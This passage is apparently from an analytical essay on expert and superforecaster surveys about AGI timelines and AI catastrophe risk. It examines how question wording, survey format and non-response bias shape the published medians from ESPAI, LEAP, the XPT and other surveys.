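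The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the other 20%. Multiplying the two figures puts the overall chance at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.)

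The safety leaders who answered the summit survey in February 2026 put the date for even odds at 2033. The summit's definition included manual work, which should have made its date later, while LEAP's required better performance, a limit on cost and the agreement of a panel, all of which should have delayed LEAP's. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The time between surveys complicates the comparison with ESPAI, but it can't explain this gap, because the summit survey came only two or three months before LEAP's.

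LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how individuals change their minds, which ESPAI's averages cannot. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point.

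Superforecasters were more cautious than the experts in 2025. By spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Over those nine months, their views on AI's overall impact moved closer to the experts', and on some measures they came to expect faster progress than the experts did. Differences between two kinds of forecaster can shrink or reverse in under a year, so they may not be lasting traits of the groups.

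### How the chance of catastrophe depends on speed

In the next LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

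| Median expert's estimate of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The fivefold difference by 2100 is as large as the headline gap between conference authors and safety leaders, so the two groups may disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. If they agreed on that, they might give similar estimates of the danger.

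That can be only part of the explanation, though. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses the best humans by 2030, sooner than the safety leaders' median date for AGI. Even in that scenario, LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, while the safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause at 25%. Most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would fall well short of extinction, so on that basis the LEAP figure should have been higher.

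However, the LEAP question would not cover disempowerment without mass deaths, which the safety leaders' figure includes. It is also hard to give a good estimate for a scenario that seems far-fetched. Experts who don't expect rapid progress may picture a somewhat faster version of the present and base their estimate on that.

Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists disagreed about whether an early disaster like this would lead to protective rules in time to prevent a larger one. Two people with the same beliefs about the technology could therefore give considerably different estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

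### Risk experts and superforecasters in 2022

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about extinction itself and grouped specialists by the risk they worked on. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. They were rewarded for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

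The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts of the risk from all causes combined. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

The AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The organisers found that experts and superforecasters differed most over AI and least over nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But a commenter on the announcement worked out that the ratios were similar, since the nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

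AI specialists rated their own subject as several times more dangerous than generalists did, and nuclear specialists did much the same. Nuclear technology already exists, and its dangers have been studied for decades. This suggests that much of the gap is not specific to AI. People who study any disaster may learn about routes to it that others overlook, or people who find disasters plausible may choose to study them.

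Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of machine learning can't explain why someone is more worried about nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster could explain the pattern, or a shared way of reasoning about events that have never happened.

The participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they did not seem to disagree mainly about how quickly AI was advancing. According to one commenter, they disagreed about whether to reason from the particulars of AI or from how seldom such predictions of disaster come true. LEAP's result is compatible with this, because even though imagining faster progress raises a person's estimate, people who expect the same progress can still start with very different estimates.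 *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

The tournament's recruitment limits what it can show about AI researchers. The organisers posted an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on a forum for effective altruists, and asked applicants to first answer questions about their views on existential risk. Analysts then sorted applicants into fields by their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The XPT's AI experts therefore differ from both ESPAI's conference authors and the leaders at the 2026 summit, and anyone who cites them as "AI experts" should mention this difference.

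Their median of 3% is still low for a group with such links. Bensinger's respondents had given a median of 30% the year before, on his question about AI not doing what its deployers intended. Much of the difference is presumably because the XPT figure counted only literal extinction this century.

Dropouts may have skewed the sample further. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter argued that forecasting tournaments are a normal activity for superforecasters but an unusual use of a professor's time. The experts who stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that humanity could soon die out. The commenter proposed recruiting academics who were just as busy but worked on unrelated subjects. If they also gave high estimates, willingness to spend months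 debating human extinction would explain more of the gap than expertise does.

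## Experiments on question wording

If wording explains much of the gap between safety specialists and conference authors, changing the wording should also change answers within a single group. AI Impacts has tested this since 2016 by randomly assigning ESPAI respondents different versions of the same question, so any difference too large to be noise comes from the question. Nobody seems to have run comparable tests on safety specialists. Wording may affect their answers less, since more of them have probably already settled on a number.

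### Tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI is on forecast dates. In 2023, the combined forecast was 2047 from respondents asked about tasks (HLMI) and 2116 from those asked about occupations (FAOL). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported a similar gap for the 2016 round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the gap was wider in 2022.

Taken literally, these forecasts describe a strange future. In the 2016 results, as the blog post *Do AI Experts Exist?* (Peter, 2017) pointed out, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people for about 75 years before they could take over every job. Jobs in which being human is itself an advantage can't explain the difference in 2023, because both definitions exclude them.

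Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This should make HLMI forecasts somewhat earlier, but it could explain a gap of decades only if respondents to the FAOL question thought a war or collapse quite likely.

The warm-up questions probably matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just written 2090 for one job can't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs, whereas HLMI respondents were never asked to consider the job hardest to automate. The jobs people named were often close to their own. Grace and colleagues counted 91 answers in computing and mathematics, the largest category, and 77 in the sciences.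 Grace wrote for AI Impacts in 2017 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts.

The hardest-case explanation is incomplete, though, because forecasts for single jobs were also too late to be consistent with those for HLMI. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers in 109. For North Americans the figures were 74 and 124 years. AI research consists of tasks, so HLMI should be able to do it. The word "occupation" itself therefore seems to affect the answers. One guess is that people may think of a job as more than its tasks, including responsibilities and relationships that are hard to list, while "every task" may remind AI researchers of the benchmarks that machines have mastered one by one.

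The effect looks less extreme when measured in probability. Adamczewski reran the original analysis and got these years for each level of probability (his FAOL date for 50% differs slightly from the published 2116):

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The group puts the probability of HLMI slightly above 50% by around 2050 and at 80% by 2110. For FAOL, the figures are near 20% and 50%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks thus lowers the group's probability by about 30 percentage points at both dates. This large effect becomes a 69-year gap only because the FAOL curve rises so slowly.

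The curve is flat partly because opinion is split. When Adamczewski looked at individual forecasts for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The year in which the average reaches 50% therefore reflects the views of few respondents.

Writers who quote a single date from ESPAI have to choose between the HLMI and FAOL questions, and most choose HLMI, which gives the earlier date. Adamczewski checked twenty academic articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a median of 2073.

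### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A smaller change to the question format had a surprisingly large effect on HLMI forecasts. The 875 people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities had a combined forecast of 50% after 17 years. For the 837 asked how likely HLMI would be after given numbers of years, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The published forecast of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057.

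The same effect appeared in narrower questions. When the question was about retail salespeople, respondents asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%, but only about 15% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or later. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had found this effect in all of their 2016 timing questions. They note that forecasting research had documented similar effects but offers no clear guidance on which format is more accurate.

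The choice of milestone and question format can together make the same group of researchers sound either excited or dismissive. The median respondent who named years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent who gave probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the view of AI researchers.

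The survey can still track changes in opinion despite framing effects, because AI Impacts has kept using the same mix of versions. In 2023, even the HLMI format with the later forecast gave an earlier date than the combined forecast from 2022, so the forecast would have moved earlier even if everyone in 2023 had answered in that format.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Wording had much less effect on risk estimates. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% is a steadier measure than the medians for comparing the three versions of ESPAI's extinction question.

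Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered this share from 47% to 41%. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real, and it is in the expected direction. Asking specifically about "human inability to control" advanced AI raised the share by four points, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. But AI Impacts reports that the same version also had the higher median in 2022, 10% compared with 5%, among different and much smaller groups. Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine.

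One of ESPAI's wording tests found no effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of them an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two groups answered almost identically, and overall 70% wanted the research to have more priority. This result helps in interpreting the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found more support for safety research than in 2016 but used a different definition. ESPAI kept the 2016 definition, and support still rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, so opinion had evidently shifted by 2022, though the new definition may also have affected the 2019 result.

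### Percentages and "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers found by far the largest wording effect in this literature, in surveys of the public. They asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, they gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

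$$0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000$$

The second answer is 750,000 times smaller than the first. If question wording swayed conference authors or safety specialists as much, their percentages would mean very little.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one commenter expected the rare examples to matter more, while another thought the format would be enough, because people associate "1 in" odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. They agreed it would be interesting to test the two separately, for instance by using "1 in X" with common events such as a coin landing tails.

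Some evidence suggests that format matters by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express mild concern might therefore pick a lower probability when answering in odds. But those findings concern how people react to numbers they read, not how they choose numbers to give, and it is hard to believe that format alone could produce a 750,000-fold change. The lightning example probably caused much of it.

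It is unclear which answer is closer to what the graduates believed. Percentages may push people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and even 1% is far too high for anyone who considers extinction nearly impossible. But 1 in 15 million is a fiftieth of the lightning figure, and few of the graduates can have had a considered reason for putting extinction at that level. Most of them probably had no stable estimate to report.

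An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be large. For example, if asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and the public's by six, the employee would be right, but the experts' median would still be far lower.

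Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that this effect explains ESPAI's 5%:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, so rounding doesn't explain 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%. It would be odd if those answers also stood for minuscule chances, and equally odd if many people sincerely believed 10% or more but hardly anyone believed 5%.
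- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it turned out to be common, the lower answers would not necessarily be the more reliable ones.
- People who think about AI risk for longer presumably come across other rare events. If such examples reliably brought estimates down, these people should give lower numbers, but ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or higher ones.

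Her first two points are convincing arguments against the idea that respondents meant a tiny number and typed a larger one. They are weaker against the possibility that the question shapes the belief, since a person with no prior view might sincerely arrive at 5% after one prompt and one in a million after another. The last point is open to the usual objection that worried people spend more time thinking about the risk. AI Impacts could settle the matter fairly easily by giving a random tenth of its respondents the "1 in X" version.

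Such an experiment also might not narrow the gap between the two groups. People without a settled view should be the easiest to influence, and conference authors are more likely than safety specialists to lack one. If odds lowered the authors' median to 0.1% and left the specialists' at 25%, the disagreement would look much bigger than it does now.

### How LEAP reported a vote forecast as a probability

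Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In 2025, LEAP gave its panellists three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

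The panellists estimated what percentage of LEAP's panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. Readers noticed in November 2025 that the Institute's text had misdescribed these estimates, and the Institute corrected it to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

An expected share of votes can be quite different from a probability. Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and $b$ the share that will choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is

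$$v = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The answer $v$ equals the probability $p$ only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). If the expert instead thinks nine in ten panellists will judge correctly whether or not rapid progress occurs, an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 16%. With eight in ten judging correctly, it implies only 5%. The answer can also be lower than the probability. If 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would wrongly report it, an answer of 23% implies a probability of 38%.

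At least one superforecaster did not answer the question as written. He said he had read it as a request for a plain probability. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, so others probably misread the question too. The published average mixes answers to different questions, and these cannot be separated.

The Institute had a sensible reason for the design. It scores its panellists, and a vote is easy to count, but nobody in 2030 will be able to say objectively which scenario came true. The Institute also argued that the report's main findings still hold despite the mistake. This seems right, since most of them rest on simpler questions about things like electricity use. But the mistake makes it harder to interpret the Institute's contrast between the 23% and predictions by heads of AI companies that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

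### One comparison in full

These experiments give a rough idea of how much of the headline gap could come from the questions. On risk, the conference authors' median of 5% in 2023 compares with 25% for the safety leaders at the 2026 summit. Odds are a better scale than percentages here because they have no ceiling. The authors' odds of catastrophe are 1 to 19 and the leaders' are 1 to 3, so the ratio is

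$$\frac{1/3}{1/19} = \frac{19}{3} \approx 6.3$$

The leaders' median date for AGI is 2033, which is 14 years before the authors' date for HLMI and 83 years before their date for FAOL. The leaders' definition of AGI uses FAOL's test almost word for word: machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. But it requires this for only 90% of roles, not every occupation.

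The surveys differ in several other ways, and for some of these there is a measurement that suggests how much the difference could matter:

| What differs | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|
| Deadline for the catastrophe | In ESPAI, a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% |
| Any cause, or AI alone | In LEAP's rapid scenario, experts gave 15% for any catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for one related to AI |
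| Tasks or occupations | 69 years in ESPAI |
| Format of the timing question | 17 years for HLMI in ESPAI |
| Date of the survey | Between 2022 and 2023, HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% |
| All jobs, or 90% of them | No experiment |
| Who was asked, and who answered | No experiment |

For risk, the closest match to the summit's question is ESPAI's 100-year version, which also had a median of 5%, so the deadline explains almost none of the difference between the groups. Including other causes could matter more. Doing so raised the odds by a factor of about 1.6 in LEAP's rapid scenario, and dividing the leaders' odds by the same factor lowers their 25% to about 17%. The ratio between the two groups' odds then falls from 6.3 to 4. This may overcorrect, because people who specialise in AI risk probably attribute more of the total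 risk to AI than LEAP's experts do.

The conference authors' median also jumps between round numbers and could easily have been 10%, which would make the ratio only about 2. Comparing the share of each group that gave high answers avoids this problem and still shows a clear difference. On the 100-year version of the question, 41% of conference authors gave at least 10%. Three-quarters of the leaders at the summit gave 14% or more, and those answers would still be above 9% after the correction for other causes. Known wording effects can shrink the disagreement on risk a good deal, but they don't remove it.

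The timeline gap is much less certain. The leaders' 2033 is an ordinary median and ESPAI's headline dates are not, so the fairest comparison uses the middle answer from those conference authors who, like the leaders, named a year for a 50% chance:

| | Conference authors, 2023 | Safety leaders, 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, headline | 2047 | 2033 | 14 years |
| HLMI, same format | 2043 | 2033 | 10 years |
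| FAOL, headline | 2116 | 2033 | 83 years |
| FAOL, same format | 2093 | 2033 | 60 years |

Matching the question format helps, but the choice of milestone still matters far more. The wording of the leaders' question is closer to full automation of labor (FAOL) than to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). However, the leaders may have had something more like HLMI in mind, because they did not first have to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, as FAOL respondents did, and the 90% threshold allows such jobs to remain.

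Older surveys suggest that a lower threshold may produce earlier dates. Before 2016, surveyors often asked when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and according to Grace the median dates ranged from 2035 to 2050. In 2016, the stricter HLMI question gave 2057 in the same format. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, with a question almost identical to HLMI, gave 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Different groups thus gave similar dates when the wording was similar, and the looser definition went with dates 7 to 22 years earlier than the 2016 HLMI date. A shift of that size would account for much or all of the ten-year gap on HLMI but only a fraction of the sixty-year gap on FAOL.

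The passage of time could matter just as much. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before October 2023, and another move of that size by February 2026 would have made conference authors' forecast earlier than the safety leaders'. If the FAOL forecast had also repeated its previous shift, a gap of 12 years would remain. LEAP is some evidence against such a complete convergence, since its experts still gave a median of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI in spring 2026, although they are not conference authors.

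Individual answers about HLMI also overlap more than the medians suggest. About 15% of the conference authors who named a year chose 2030 or earlier, which is sooner than the typical safety leader's answer. Answers about FAOL hardly overlap, since about 85% of the conference authors who named a year chose 2043 or later and nobody at the summit gave a date after 2045.

No correction can show what conference authors would have said in February 2026, or what the safety leaders would have said about FAOL if they had first answered five questions on particular jobs. Adding the measured shifts together is also risky, because each comes from a different group and they may not be independent. None of the experiments addresses how people in either group came to take part, because only the questions were randomised.

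## Evidence on who answers the surveys

If researchers who worry about AI were more likely than others to answer ESPAI, its 5% median would overstate the concern of conference authors in general, and the real gap between them and safety specialists would be wider than the measured one. For example, if the conference authors' true median were 2%, the safety leaders' 25% would be 12.5 times as high, rather than five times.

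The error depends on how many people did not answer and on how much they differ from those who did:

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar{y}_{\text{answered}} - \bar{y}_{\text{did not answer}})$$

Here $r$ is the response rate and $\bar{y}$ is a group's average, or the share of it that holds some view. In the 2023 ESPAI, $r$ was 0.15, so 85% of any difference between respondents and non-respondents carries over into the results. Of those who responded, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9%, if no non-respondents would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires evidence about non-respondents.

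### Reasons to suspect bias

AI Impacts has links to the safety community. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the survey's funders. The invitation emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but they also gave the names and affiliations of some team members and linked to earlier rounds, which had been widely publicized. A recipient who remembered that publicity could have guessed that the survey would include questions about extinction.

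Thomas Dietterich is the best-known researcher who declined to take the survey because of its content. He disliked its perspective and objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the questions, but thought the survey should have encouraged careful analysis of each risk instead of asking how much to worry.

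Some critics of the survey took part in it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted participating because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Other people stayed out for reasons unrelated to risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that this habit makes samples more junior. She also complained that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix that omission, because it would not add people who were never invited.

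A commenter on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that the survey's 15% response rate was too low. Many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and the commenter thought bias especially likely on such a loaded subject. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for this kind of survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but it doesn't make the results more accurate, because other large surveys may be biased too.

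### How AI Impacts tried to limit it

Paying people should reduce bias, because it attracts respondents who have no interest in the subject. In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether payment raises the response rate by offering $50 for a survey of about 16 minutes to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. Larger payments may not raise the rate further. Grace said an earlier trial of $100 had, if anything, lowered it, though a commenter found this hard to believe.

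About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. If sceptics disliked the subject enough to stay away in large numbers, many more respondents would probably have left on reaching it. This argument is much weaker for the 2022 round, in which only 73% finished.

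People could also open the survey and leave without answering anything, as 492 did in 2023. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In the worst case, all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of less than 5%. Adding them would lower the share giving at least 5% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. But if even one in ten of them would have given 5% or more, the median would not change.

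Grace also varied the sender details in the 2022 invitations. Some carried the logo of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI or AI Impacts, or a combination of these, and others had none. Every combination of logos she tried had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. The listed affiliations made more difference, but in no sensible pattern. The response rate was especially high when only Oxford was listed and especially low when Oxford was listed with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent small batches and changed other parts of the email as she went.

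Even if response rates were equal, the logos could still have affected who responded. A MIRI logo might attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones, leaving the response rate unchanged but the answers quite different. To rule this out, AI Impacts would have to compare the answers people gave under each logo.

### Known differences between respondents and non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were clearly less likely to answer, and their opinions indicate which way this skews the results:

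| Group | Participation | How its answers differed | Likely error in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics | Little or none on risk |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad | Extreme outcomes slightly overstated |
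| Authors with over 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the average | 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, compared with 57.8% overall | Almost none |
| People who took their first degree in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the average | HLMI 11 years earlier, and a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment | Risk understated and dates too late |

These errors are small. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give a high estimate, correcting their numbers would change the overall share of high estimates by less than one point. Correcting for Asia matters more because about 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question had studied there. If researchers from Asia had responded at the average rate, that figure would have been about 46%, and the HLMI date would have been a little under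 a year earlier. The same correction would make conference authors look more worried about risk, narrowing the gap with specialists.

### What the checks cannot detect

None of these comparisons measures opinion directly. Academics of the same age, country and citation count can disagree about extinction, so a sample can look representative even if the worried ones were more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledged this after the 2016 round, when they compared respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small demographic differences. They could rule out a large bias from the characteristics they had measured, but not from others.

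In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 people answered, out of tens of thousands invited. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from present problems. People who said they were too busy might have found the time if they had been more worried. Grace thinks opinion could account for something like 10% of refusals at most, though 12 answers are far too few to support that figure. If opinion did account for 10%, and all of those people put the risk below 5% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change.

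A more direct test is to contact people whose opinions are already on record. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from ESPAI's 2016 round. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them could be matched to usable earlier forecasts. In 2016, the combined forecast of those 49 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, compared with 2058 for all the 2016 respondents, calculated in the same way. The people more willing to answer a second survey had therefore expected HLMI slightly later, if anything.

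That is mildly reassuring about timelines. But a group of 49 could easily differ from the rest by four years by chance. The people who replied were also less likely than the others to have studied in Asia, which would also make their forecast dates later. The comparison doesn't cover risk, and it leaves out everyone who refuses all such surveys.

AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents answer differently. Another option is to phone or visit a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents and ask them a single question about extinction. A high response rate in that small group would be more informative than another thousand replies by email.

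### How much bias it would take to change the 5%

The published answers make it possible to work out how much bias the 5% median could withstand. One common suspicion is that people with a special interest in AI risk filled the sample. Suppose that the 10.3% who had given "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines all gave above-median estimates, and remove them. The middle of the remaining group is then at the old 45th percentile, since

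$$\frac{100 - 10.3}{2} \approx 44.9$$

For extremely bad outcomes, 42.2% of respondents gave less than 5%, so the person at the 45th percentile still gave at least 5%. In terms of shares, the proportion giving 5% or more falls from 57.8% to

$$\frac{57.8 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} \approx 53\%$$

and the median stays at 5%. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile is also 5% on the questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment.

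Removing the whole group overcorrects, because some people with a special interest belong in the sample. In LEAP, invitees with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. If ESPAI's most interested respondents were overrepresented to the same degree, correcting for it would lower the share giving at least 5% only to about 55%.

The median is this stable partly because so many people answered exactly 5%. Removing the same 10.3% of respondents would change other figures more. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to about 31%. The mean would probably fall considerably too, since a few very high answers contribute much of it.

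A milder bias spread across the whole sample would do more damage than a small group of enthusiasts. Let $s$ be the share of respondents who gave a high estimate, and suppose such people were $k$ times as likely as others to answer. The true share is then

$$t = \frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

| How many times as likely worried people were to answer | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
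|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% |

The median drops below 5% once $k$ exceeds about 1.37. That would happen if, for instance, 17.4% of the researchers who put the risk at 5% or more had answered the survey, compared with 12.7% of the others. None of AI Impacts' checks could detect such a small difference.

In the discussion of Grace's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated $k$. He thought 3 was implausibly high because the invitation was about progress in AI, and he would have been surprised even by 2. The largest demographic effects were around 1.5, and he thought that was a reasonable guess for the effect of opinion too, in either direction. He estimated that if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the true figure might be 30% or 50%.

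So a bias that one of the survey's defenders considered plausible would be enough to bring the median on this question below 5%. But even if worried people had been three times as likely to answer, about one conference author in six would still give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. People who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, which is hard to explain if strongly worried respondents produced the result.

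Christiano also pointed out that non-response distorts comparisons between questions or between years less. If the same sort of people answer each time, a change in their forecasts is probably real. But the higher completion rate in 2023 calls for some caution. If unconcerned people were the most likely to abandon the 2022 survey, some of the fall in risk estimates between the two rounds came from more of them finishing in 2023.

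### Surveys by other teams

In the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was only 2%, which could be a sign that ESPAI's figure is too high. The survey's response rate was similar to ESPAI's (17% according to one paper on it, 20% according to the other), and Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels" of bias.

However, far more people skipped questions than in ESPAI. Including those contacted a second time, 608 people responded in some form, but only 373 (61%) answered the question about long-run outcomes, compared with 97% in ESPAI's 2023 round. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the sample, which may explain some of the missing answers. Non-response could therefore also have skewed the 2% figure. The team was also not independent of AI Impacts, because Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had worked with Grace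 on the 2016 survey.

AI Impacts thinks its own methods are better than those of the University College London survey, and cites the latter's response rate of 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the London team counted everyone who started the survey while AI Impacts counted only the people in the final analysis. The two surveys are easier to compare stage by stage:

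| | ESPAI, 2023 | London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (18%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's response rates were between about 2.3 and 3.5 times London's, although part of the difference may be that AI Impacts left out addresses that didn't work. The London team (O'Donovan and colleagues) did not pay respondents. It also excluded about 20% of the completed surveys because those respondents had not clicked "yes" on a consent form. This is probably not a serious problem, since there is no obvious reason why it would favour one opinion about AI.

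O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their sample has some self-selection bias. That bias could easily run in the opposite direction from ESPAI's, because a survey by a department that studies science and society may appeal to researchers who care about present-day harms. The bias matters less for London's main result. If the people most worried about existential risk had been half as likely as others to answer, the true share naming it as their greatest worry would be 6.6% rather than 3.4%, still a minority.

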